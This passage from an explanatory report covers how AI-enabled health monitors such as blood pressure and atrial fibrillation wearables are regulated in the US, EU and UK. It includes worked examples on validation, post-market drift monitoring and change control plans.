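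If a woman's blood pressure averages 145/92, which is stage 2 hypertension, WHOOP's band can show her a number close to that but cannot connect it with hypertension. Hilo can show her a similar number as a measurement of her blood pressure. Apple's watch never shows a number. It may notify her that she might have hypertension, but in Apple's study it sent no notification to 46% of people with stage 2 hypertension.

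The product that shows a number for wellness purposes needs the least evidence before sale, although a customer may well use that number in the same way as Hilo's. Apple had to run a study because its notification names a disease. These differences follow from regulating products by their intended use, but they give companies a reason to show the number and leave the interpretation to the customer.

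The wellness guidance's condition that values be validated is also weaker than it sounds, because it does not require anything like the FDA's change test for cuffless devices. A device that only repeated its first cuff reading could therefore pass a simple comparison on a group of people at rest, and its maker could display its readings as a daily trend.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

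For products that do need authorization, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a submission should contain when the software includes an AI model. The draft, issued on January 7, 2025, applies to all three routes and covers, among other things, a description of the model and its development, risk assessment, data management, validation, cybersecurity and performance monitoring after sale.

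Using AI does not by itself require a maker to take the De Novo route. The FDA may find an AI device equivalent to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A model that estimates blood pressure from pulse waves could therefore use as its predicate an older cuffless monitor that relies on a simple formula.

The FDA recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly, but the results need not be equal. In its summary, Apple treats its feature's lower sensitivity in younger and lighter people as clinically acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk, and the FDA cleared the feature. Apple's argument is reasonable up to a point, but the feature is still more likely to miss undiagnosed hypertension in a 45-year-old than in an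 older person.

The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs and where it may fail. A second example shows how a maker could put the card in the public 510(k) summary. If companies adopted these cards, hospitals could compare products without searching through long documents. The cards would also fill many of the gaps in public summaries, most of which do not give participants' ages. But a complete card can still describe a poor study, and the draft recommends cards but does not require them.

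The draft still appears to be unfinished. The FDA's plan for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, put a final version on the agency's second-priority list. MedTech Dive later reported that the fiscal 2027 plan again includes AI guidance among its priorities. Such guidance is not binding, but companies tend to follow it because reviewers may ask for the same information.

### Decision support and the TEMPO pilot

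The law exempts some software used by doctors and nurses from the device rules. The software must support a health professional and let them review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on that advice. It also must not analyze a medical image or a "pattern or signal" from a sensor system. The exemption does not cover alerts sent to consumers.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption twice in January 2026. According to Squire Patton Boggs, a single blood pressure result from a legally marketed device counts as medical information, which exempt software may use. Continuous readings count as a pattern, and software that analyzes them is generally a device. Software that uses the vital signs a nurse records during a visit might therefore be exempt, while software that reads the stream from a chest patch would not.

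Whether software needs FDA review also depends on how urgent its prediction is. Gonzalez and Newberger give the example of software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to require authorization for it. If the same software predicted a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, it would need review. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say where the line falls between those two cases. A model that forecasts deterioration on a ward within a day would clearly need review.

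TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, is a separate FDA pilot announced in December 2025. It is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, including hypertension. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while patients in the program use their devices. In return, the companies collect performance data and share it with the agency. This could produce some of the outcome evidence that most AI devices lack, but only if someone compares these patients with similar patients who do not have the device.

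### The argument over lighter oversight

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary argues that companies and investors need predictable rules, and that the agency's old approach does not suit software that keeps improving. For products that make no medical-grade claims, he would let doctors "choose from a competitive marketplace" (quoted in Al-Faruque). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* also links the update to a growing lack of clarity as sensors and AI advanced.

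The FDA applied its old policy unevenly. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, large companies had long sold watches that displayed heart rate and warned of high values, while smaller companies that asked the FDA about similar products learned that theirs were devices. Thomas Kingsley, a physician quoted in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), thinks the guidance largely formalizes how the agency was already treating such products. That is a fair description of heart-rate trackers, but the warning to WHOOP makes it hard to apply to blood pressure.

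Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University who studies wearables, thinks the policy moves the work of checking accuracy from manufacturers to consumers and doctors. *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* (Martinez, 2026) summarizes a commentary that Dunn and her colleagues published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June. They object mainly that the FDA asks for "validated" values without defining validation. The agency sets no minimum requirements for a validation study's size, design or range of participants, and it doesn't require independent testing or publication.

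Dunn also believes that people often check a high reading with an FDA-cleared device but may accept a normal one. Suppose a wearable's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and a systolic reading of 130 or more prompts a cuff check. Someone whose true pressure is 125 has a 27% chance of a reading of at least 130, and the cuff will correct the error. Someone whose true pressure is 135 has the same chance of a reading below 130, but nobody will check it. Dunn acknowledges that her account is anecdotal, so the size of the problem is unknown.

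This weakens Makary's appeal to the market. Customers can tell whether a band is comfortable or its battery runs down, but they can't tell whether its blood pressure estimate is off by 10 mmHg unless they also use a cuff. Doctors can't easily tell either if the maker doesn't publish its validation study. Competition could reward accuracy if buyers had comparable figures, but the guidance doesn't require companies to provide them.

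Dunn and her colleagues want minimum validation standards for wellness products that produce clinically relevant measurements, and a clear notice when the FDA has not evaluated a measurement. They do not propose a full FDA review for every wearable. Requiring each maker to publish its error figures, including how well the device tracks changes in blood pressure, would be a modest addition and would help buyers judge the devices.

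### GAO's policy options

The August 2026 report from GAO sets out three options for policymakers, without recommending one.

The first option is to continue current activities, such as the federal pilots and voluntary testing by companies and hospitals. This needs no new program, but GAO warns that it could leave some problems unsolved and make others worse.

Another option is to help hospitals and clinics fit wearables into their work. They could agree on who receives the data, who must respond and how to protect privacy, which might also ease doctors' worries about liability. The money and staff would have to come from other priorities, and results would vary between sites. Better procedures would help clinics respond to correct alerts but would not make the devices more accurate.

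The remaining option comes closest to addressing Dunn's concerns. Policymakers could encourage manufacturers to have their products independently certified, and list the certified ones in a public database for patients and clinicians. The FDA already keeps a list of wearables it has authorized, but that list does not help someone choose between two wellness products, whereas certification could cover both authorized wearables and wellness products.

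GAO sees two main drawbacks. Testing could raise development costs enough to favor large, established companies, and a certificate separate from FDA review could confuse people. A shopper might take "certified" to mean that the FDA had cleared the product for diagnosis. The database would have to list which tests each product had passed, because a certificate for resting heart rate does not cover blood pressure.

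## Europe and the United Kingdom: device law and the AI Act

The main law on medical devices in the European Union is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745. The maker of a medical monitor classifies the device itself and, for most monitors, hires a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to check medical devices. It does not apply to a central agency like the FDA. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker can add the CE mark and sell the device in every member state. The EU's AI Act will add duties for most AI-based monitors in August 2028.

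### Intended purpose and Rule 11

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on how its maker describes it, as in the United States. Under the MDR, this description is called the intended purpose and comes from the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation and any advertising. Medical purposes include diagnosing, monitoring and predicting disease, and investigating a "physiological or pathological process or state".

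*Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) treats a smartwatch app as a medical device if, for example, it sends alerts about irregular heartbeats in order to detect arrhythmia. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which every member state has a representative. It is not binding, but makers and notified bodies rely on it.

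Rule 11 of the MDR then sorts medical software into classes:

- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if it monitors vital physiological parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
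- All other medical software is in class I.

If several parts of the rule apply, the strictest one decides the class. The guidance lists breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, blood gases and body temperature among the vital parameters. Measuring one of these puts software in class IIb only if a change in it would be immediately dangerous, which depends on where people use the device.

| Example in the guidance | Class | Part of Rule 11 |
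|---|---|---|
| Readings of vital signs at routine check-ups or at home | IIa | Monitoring |
| Continuous monitoring of vital processes in intensive care | IIb | Monitoring |
| App that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a doctor, to guide diagnosis | IIb | Decisions |
| Image analysis that guides treatment of acute stroke | III | Decisions |

The same blood pressure algorithm could therefore be class IIa at home and class IIb in intensive care. The heartbeat app is class IIb even at home because the stricter part of the rule applies to it.

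The class of a sepsis alert can depend heavily on how its maker describes it. The guidance includes an illustrative grid that combines the severity of the condition with the role of the software. For a critical condition, software that diagnoses is in class III, software that "drives clinical management" is in class IIb, and software that only informs management is in class IIa. A maker could therefore move its alert from class III to class IIa by claiming that it informs management rather than diagnoses sepsis, although a hospital might use the alert in the same way.

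The MDCG revised the guidance on June 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* reports that the structure of Rule 11 did not change.

### An American wellness band in Europe

The FDA now lets some wristbands show blood pressure without review if their makers claim no medical use. The MDR also excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, so a maker could try the same argument in Europe, but the EU has no equivalent policy setting conditions for blood pressure estimates. *Software*, a page from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, says that makers are responsible for assessing whether their software is a medical device, and that this almost always has to be done case by case.

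The band does more than store data and produces a result for an individual, so it would pass the MDCG's other tests for medical software, and its status would depend on its purpose. A band sold only to show how sleep and exercise relate to blood pressure might stay outside the MDR. The maker would find it harder to defend that exclusion if the band also suggested seeing a doctor when a value was out of range, as the FDA allows, because the obvious reason for such a message is possible disease. Advertising "medical-grade" readings would also count against the maker.

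The two systems also treat risk differently. The FDA argued that WHOOP's feature could falsely reassure people with hypertension. Under the MDCG guidance, the risk of harm affects only the software's class, not whether it is a device.

If a national authority decided that the band was a device, it would probably be in class IIa, like other devices that measure vital signs at home. The maker would then need a clinical evaluation and a notified body's certificate, whereas in the United States it can sell the band based on its own validation. Claims about prevention could also put a product in class IIa. A May 2025 draft of the revised MDCG guidance gives that class to software that analyzes arterial stiffness to help prevent illness.

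### Clinical evaluation of an atrial fibrillation detector

For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical files for a sample of its products. Before issuing a certificate, it must assess at least one device from each category in class IIa, or from each narrower "generic device group" in class IIb. A company with several similar monitors may therefore get its certificate before anyone outside the company has examined the file for every monitor. In the United States, each new type of monitor that needs clearance has its own 510(k) or De Novo submission.

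The manufacturer must support its medical claims with clinical evidence. MDCG guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts. Suppose a watch app screens people aged 65 or over for atrial fibrillation and advises those it flags to have an ECG.

1. *Valid clinical association* means that the app's output is linked to the condition. The company can rely mainly on published studies and guidelines, because the link between an irregular pulse and atrial fibrillation is well established. If the app also turned minutes of atrial fibrillation into a stroke risk, the company would need further evidence, since short episodes carry less risk than long ones.
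2. *Technical performance* means that the software turns its input into the right output reliably. The company could compare the intervals between pulses with a simultaneous ECG while people rest, walk and sleep, and report the results by skin tone. It should also report how many recordings the app rejects.
3. *Clinical performance* means that the output identifies atrial fibrillation in the intended users. This takes a study in people aged 65 or over, with an ECG as the reference.

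Technical performance roughly covers verification and analytical validation in the V3 framework, and the other two parts cover clinical validation.

Suppose 600 people in the intended age group wear the watch and an ECG patch for two weeks.

| | Atrial fibrillation | No atrial fibrillation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 505 | 511 |
| No usable watch data | 6 | 36 | 42 |
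| Total | 48 | 552 | 600 |

Sensitivity is 86% among people with usable data (36 of 42) and 75% among everyone with the condition (36 of 48). With only 48 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure is about 61% to 85%. The PPV is 77%, which is good support for advising a person over 65 to have an ECG after an alert.

The result would not support selling the app to all adults. If 0.5% of them have atrial fibrillation and the app's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value falls to 16%. The company would have to limit the app's intended purpose to older people or run another study.

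The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity or PPV. The maker has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, given the current state of the art, and the notified body judges whether it has done so. A new clinical study is generally required only for implants and class III devices, so the maker of a class IIa or IIb monitor may be able to rely on existing data. These rules are flexible, but two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether a sensitivity or PPV of 75% is acceptable.

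### What the AI Act adds

MDCG (2025) explains how the two laws fit together in a question-and-answer document that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed. AI software counts as high-risk under the AI Act's product rules if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. All AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III therefore qualify, as do some in class I, such as those with a measuring function. The atrial fibrillation detector would be high-risk whether it is in class IIa or IIb. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR.

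A model that a hospital builds for its own patients under the MDR's in-house exemption does not meet these conditions, because no notified body is involved. The same deterioration model could therefore be high-risk when a company sells it but not when a hospital makes it.

The Act adds duties in four areas that matter for monitors.

The AI Act's data governance rules require the maker to document how it manages its training, validation and testing data, to look for biases that could affect health or cause discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act defines "validation data" as data used to tune a model and "testing data" as data used to evaluate it independently. Results that a company reports on its "validation data" may therefore be much weaker evidence than clinical validation.

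The data must represent the people who will use the device. In its answers, the MDCG mentions age, sex, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition. It asks for samples large enough to generalize from but, unlike the FDA in its draft for cuffless devices, gives no numbers.

The software must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. For the watch app, a useful log would include the software version, each alert and each period when the signal was too poor to assess. The maker could use these logs to learn how often the app fails to collect usable data outside a study, but may never see them if they stay on the wearer's watch for privacy.

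The AI Act's human oversight requirement means that a person must be able to understand the system's output and intervene. On a ward, a nurse can check the patient and dismiss a false alarm. The requirement fits a consumer watch less well. The Act addresses much of its required information to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. The MDCG warns that a deployer is not the same as a "user" under the MDR, a term that includes laypeople. The MDR's rules on clear instructions still protect the wearer, but there may be nobody with medical training watching the alerts.

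The Act also requires testing against measures and thresholds that the maker has set in advance. Makers can combine the paperwork for the Act and the MDR in one technical file, and the notified body's MDR assessment also covers the AI requirements.

### The dates now in force

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through a simplification law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation was published on July 24, 2026, and entered into force on July 27.

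| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| AI for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

The table follows a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The law firm Cobalt says the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines that companies need are unfinished. The delay does not suspend the MDR, so a monitor that goes on sale in 2027 still needs a clinical evaluation and, in most cases, a notified body.

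Lawmakers also argued over whether the AI Act's duties should apply directly to medical devices. The Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Products covered by Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements in full. Products covered by Section B are regulated mainly under sector law, and only a few provisions of the Act apply to them directly. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted on March 26 to move every law in Section A, including the MDR, to Section B. Under the political deal of May 7, medical devices stay in Section A, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

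### The proposed revision of the device law

The question is still open because the European Commission's proposal to revise the MDR, published on December 16, 2025, includes the same move to Section B. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would also relax the classification of some devices, end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, create routes for breakthrough devices and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable.

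RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their position in the Council on December 8, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, so the current MDR remains in force.

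If a monitor moved from class IIa to ordinary class I, it would no longer need assessment by a notified body, and under the AI Act's current test it would also stop being high-risk.

### Duplicated duties or lost safeguards

Industry wants one set of rules, and MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that AI risks belong in device law because they cannot be separated from the device itself. Its first example is the risk to patients from an AI-enabled glucose monitor. The trade association also argues that moving devices to Section B would not reduce safety checks. Its second example is software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. The maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity under the MDR, and the association argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat that work without making patients safer.

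Delay can also harm patients. The European Commission (2025) found that weaknesses in the current device rules affect device availability and hinder innovation, which damages care and safety. Small companies have fewer staff to handle two laws, and small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry, according to an estimate in the proposal text published by the Council of the EU.

Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patients' interests, makes the opposing case in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It argues that AI devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that give it meaning. It does not think that copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR would close the gap.

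TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that the Council's position would reduce independent checks and weaken safety requirements for AI. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from those checks. TÜV-Verband proposes cheaper and lighter assessments for makers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

Industry's complaint about duplication is partly right. A company should not have to run the atrial fibrillation study twice, and standards written separately for each law could conflict. But the MDCG already allows one technical file, so there may be less extra paperwork than industry suggests. The MDCG also states that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds automatic logging and detailed rules for training data. Patients would lose little from a single system if lawmakers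 wrote those duties into the MDR in full, but postponing them would leave the gap that Health Action International describes.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain did not adopt the MDR. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. Under the 2002 Regulations, much diagnostic software falls into class I, where manufacturers declare conformity themselves. Software that directly monitors vital processes usually belongs in a higher class and needs independent assessment.

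To sell a device in Great Britain, a maker can rely on its CE mark or obtain the British equivalent, a UKCA mark, through a UK approved body. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices that comply with the MDR until June 30, 2030, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed accepting them indefinitely. For most makers of monitors, European certification therefore matters more than a separate British review. The MHRA also plans a faster route for devices already authorized in countries such as the United States.

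The MHRA runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where its rules do not suit AI. In it, companies, regulators and health-service staff work through problems with real products under supervision. The agency chose five products for the pilot in December 2024. The closest to a vital-sign monitor was Lenus Stratify, which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse. Another, made by Newton's Tree, monitors how AI tools perform after hospitals install them.

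The pilot focused on explaining a model's output to clinicians, finding errors in AI-generated text and tracking performance in use. These are useful subjects for new guidance, but the pilot was too small and its products too varied to set an accuracy standard for monitors. Taking part does not count as approval. A second phase, with seven products, began in autumn 2025.

Wider changes may come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The MHRA set it up in September 2025 and asked it to recommend a new framework in 2026. Any change to the law itself would need further legislation.

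### Principles that regulators share

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice in October 2021. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, issued its own version. In short, it asks makers to:

1. understand the intended use and involve people with the right expertise throughout;
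2. follow good software engineering, device design and security practice;
3. evaluate the device with data that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training and test data independent;
5. choose a reference standard that suits the purpose;
6. fit the model to the available data and the intended use;
7. assess how well people and the AI perform together;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
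9. give users clear and essential information;
10. monitor the model in use and manage the risks of retraining it.

The fourth principle rules out shuffling one person's overlapping windows between training and test data, and the fifth rules out labels calculated from the model's own inputs. Testing the watch app alone would not satisfy the seventh principle, because the result also depends on whether the wearer understands the alert and gets an ECG.

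The principles are not binding and set no sample sizes or error limits. A manufacturer can use one well-designed study in several countries, but must still find out from each regulator how many people the study needs and how accurate the device has to be.

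## Monitoring and changing a model after it is on sale

A maker tests a monitor on particular people, with particular sensors and software, and all of these change once the product is on sale. A price cut may bring in younger buyers. A new watch or a firmware update may change the signal. Doctors may adopt a new threshold for hypertension, so some alerts no longer count as correct even though the watch works as before. The maker may also replace the machine-learning model.

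Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, users or accuracy after release. FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. It is better to distinguish between kinds of drift because they need different responses.

### Inputs, prevalence and accuracy

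A shift in inputs means the readings no longer look like those in the training data. Cold weather, for example, weakens the optical signal. The model may still be accurate if it relies on features that survive in a weak signal, so a shift in inputs is a reason to check accuracy but does not prove that it has fallen.

A shift in prevalence means the condition has become more or less common among users. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while the number of alerts and the PPV change.

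A loss of accuracy means that sensitivity or specificity has fallen. This could happen if many users began taking a drug that changes the shape of the pulse wave but not their blood pressure.

A successful product can cause drift even if nobody changes its software. Apple's hypertension feature is only for people without a diagnosis. Suppose 10,000 people use it, with the prevalence and accuracy found in Apple's study. About 3,140 have hypertension, and the watch notifies 1,294 of them. If half of those 1,294 get a diagnosis and turn the feature off, prevalence among the remaining users falls to 27%. If the watch flags the same people every month, its sensitivity among the remaining users falls to 26%, because half the people it can detect have left.

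### A monitoring system in five steps

1. *Log inputs and alerts.* For each user, record the watch model, software version, amount of usable data, risk score and any alert. Include the users with too little data for a result.
2. *Compare the logs with a baseline.* The best baseline is an earlier group of customers at the same stage of use. Most of the false alerts in Apple's two-year study came in the first month, so the alert rate will probably fall in a user's second month even if nothing is wrong.
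3. *Sample cases for confirmation.* Choose users at random, both with and without alerts, and give them the reference measurement.
4. *Investigate.* Break the results down by watch model, firmware, age, skin tone and season to find where the change began.
5. *Correct the problem.* Restore the previous version, move the threshold, retrain the model or warn users. Then test the correction on people whose data played no part in designing it.

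The breakdown in step 4 is worth running even when the overall figures look normal. Suppose a firmware fault stops the watch from detecting any hypertension in 500 of the 10,000 users. Total alerts would fall from about 1,822 to 1,757, which could easily be chance, but alerts among those 500 users would fall from 91 to 26, which is very unlikely to be chance. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a company makes 40 comparisons a month and investigates every result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it will investigate about two false alarms each month.

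Privacy rules can hinder the first three steps. Apple, for example, would have to rely on volunteers, who may differ from other users.

### When the alert rate falls

The expected alert rate combines correct and false alerts:

alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

With Apple's figures, the rate is 0.412 × 0.314 + 0.077 × 0.686 = 18.2%. If sensitivity falls to 35% and nothing else changes, the rate drops to 16.3%.

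Among 10,000 users, if only chance affected the rate, it would fall between about 17.5% and 19.0% in 95% of months, so a rate of 16.3% would stand out. Among 500 users, the range would be about 15% to 22%, so the same drop could go unnoticed.

These ranges are correct only if the company knows the baseline precisely. Apple's study had 1,863 people in its main analysis, which gives a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points on the 18.2%, nearly as large as the drop. Apple also chose some participants for their risk factors. A baseline from thousands of early customers would be much better.

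Even a clear drop in the alert rate is not enough to identify its cause. If sensitivity stays at 41.2% but prevalence falls from 31.4% to 25.6%, the alert rate is also 16.3%.

| Per 10,000 users | Baseline | Sensitivity falls to 35% | Prevalence falls to 25.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 3,140 | 3,140 | 2,560 |
| Correct alerts | 1,294 | 1,099 | 1,055 |
| False alerts | 528 | 528 | 573 |
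| Alert rate | 18.2% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Hypertension among people with an alert | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| Hypertension among people without an alert | 23% | 24% | 18% |

A rise in specificity to 95.1% would also produce the same alert rate, although that would be an improvement. Changes can also cancel each other out. If sensitivity fell to 35% while prevalence rose to 38.5%, the alert rate would stay at 18.2% and the monitoring system would detect no change.

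Only confirmed diagnoses can separate these explanations, and the company needs to collect them from users who did not receive an alert. The share of these users with hypertension is 24% under one explanation and 18% under the other, and about 300 people would give an 80% chance of telling the two apart. Among users who received an alert, the shares are 68% and 65%. Telling those apart reliably would take about 2,300 people, more than the number who received an alert.

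Ordinary medical records are a poor substitute for a random sample, because an alert prompts people to see a doctor. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 35%, and doctors diagnose 60% of the hypertensive people who received an alert but only 10% of those who did not. The records would contain 659 diagnoses with an alert and 204 without one. An analyst using them would calculate a sensitivity of 76% instead of 35%.

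### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a maker must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software. Since December 2022, the law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in a submission. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes listed in it without another submission.

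FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance dated August 2025, covers AI-enabled devices on all three routes to market. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. For a hypertension alert, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Contents | Hypothetical example |
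|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and its limits | Retrain the model with data from a new watch |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and update procedures | Test 2,000 new people; allow sensitivity to be at most 3 points lower |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Retraining may help younger users but cause more false alerts in older ones |

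Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, the changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and the agency prefers a short list of specific ones. Updates may apply to every device or only to one hospital or patient. The FDA will also consider plans that let software update itself, but the agency wants clear limits on how far such a model can change. If the maker can't resolve a new version's test failure, it should record the failure and not release that version. Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission.

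The main advantage is speed. If a company finds that its model misses hypertension in younger people, it can retrain, test and release a better version without waiting for another review. The drawback is that the FDA reviews the method in advance but not each updated model before release. A vague pass mark or a badly chosen test group could therefore affect several updates before anyone outside the company notices.

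Plans are also harder to use internationally. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which describes the same three parts. The Forum warns that some countries may not accept these plans, and that those that do may disagree about which changes need authorization. A company could have to maintain different versions of a model for different countries.

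### Apple's plan for hypertension notifications

The clearance documents that FDA published for Apple's feature include a summary of its plan. Apple may:

- retrain the model and adjust its basic settings;
- change the characteristics of the PPG input and the way the model processes it;
- add demographic information as an input;
- store the model's numbers less precisely, which makes it smaller and faster;
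- change the rule for sending a notification;
- reduce the minimum amount of data needed for one.

The model is not allowed to keep learning on users' watches. Apple has to finish training and lock each version before releasing it. It also has to update the instructions to describe the change and how the new version performs.

The plan contains two tests. In the single-watch test, participants wear one watch on their preferred wrist, and Apple compares the updated feature with the first release. In the dual-watch test, which is for an updated watch platform, participants wear a watch on each wrist for 30 days. Apple randomly assigns the watches to wrists, and participants swap them on day 15. This design is sensible because both watches record the same person over the same month, and the swap helps separate differences between the watches from differences between the wrists.

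Each test has to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new version is not worse than the first release by more than a set margin. As with the FDA's draft criteria for oximeters, the whole confidence interval has to stay within the limit, which favors precise studies. Testing both versions on the same people makes the comparison much more precise. With 585 hypertensive people in each of two separate groups, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would be about 5.6 percentage points. If the same 585 people tried both versions, and the versions gave different results for 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points.

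The public summary gives neither the permitted margin nor the sample size, so outsiders can't tell whether Apple may let sensitivity fall by one percentage point or by five.

Two of the permitted changes need particular care. Reducing the minimum data would give results to people who wear the watch irregularly, but averaging half as many segments gives about 1.4 times the random error. A study of people who wear the watch all day would barely test the effect of this added error, so Apple should report accuracy separately for people near the new minimum. Adding age or weight as an input could raise overall sensitivity while making the model depend less on the pulse wave. The feature already misses hypertension more often in younger and lighter people, and this change might make that worse even if the overall result passed. Apple states in its summary that the plan includes demographic requirements,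 but does not explain them.

### Whether small losses add up

If each update is allowed to be slightly less accurate than the version before it, the losses can add up, as they could along a chain of predicates. Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how repeated updates affect a model's accuracy under different approval rules. The margin for an acceptable drop was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each update looks reasonable on its own, but after eight of them both measures are 5 points lower. Accuracy consistently declined under a rule that compared each new version only with the last approved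 one.

If every version is compared with the first release, as Apple's summary describes, a margin of 3 points would keep sensitivity from falling much below 38% however many updates Apple made. But this rule does not preserve improvements, so if one update raised sensitivity to 50%, the next could lower it to 39% and still pass. In another simulation, where new versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better, comparing only with the first release performed worst and did little better than approving everything.

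Feng and colleagues tested stricter rules that compare each candidate with all the versions approved before it and limit the errors that build up over repeated tests. These rules kept bio-creep under control without blocking many good updates. Limiting these errors matters because a company can keep submitting new versions. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass.

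In the 2024 text, FDA recommends testing a changed device against both the original and the latest version, and describing the combined effect of all the changes. This would catch most of what a plan misses if it compares changes only with the first release. Apple's full plan may include such a test, but the public summary does not mention one.

Another rule is meant to stop losses in performance from passing between products. A competitor that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. But if the original maker later obtains a new clearance that covers the changed version, that version can also become a predicate, so the baseline for comparison can still fall over successive clearances.

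Drift further weakens the comparison. If the first release now detects only 35% of cases because its users have changed, a new version that detects 33% could count as non-inferior. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed a constant population, so their rules do not solve this problem. A plan should also set a minimum sensitivity that does not depend on the old version's current performance.

### Why missed diagnoses rarely appear in incident reports

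US makers must report to the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. This reporting works reasonably well for a battery that burns someone's wrist, because both the injury and its cause are obvious.

A missed diagnosis is much harder to notice. Suppose a man with undiagnosed hypertension never gets a notification from his watch and has a stroke four years later. His doctors may not know that he wore a watch. If they do, they have little reason to blame it, because it did not break down and its instructions warn that it can miss hypertension. Even if the watch's sensitivity later fell from 41% to 35%, nobody could detect the drop from a single patient's history.

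False alerts are easier to notice because a cuff check can show that they are wrong, but they seldom cause an injury serious enough to report. A low number of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is still accurate.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall does not always mean that customers send a product back. For software, it can mean a correction or a warning.

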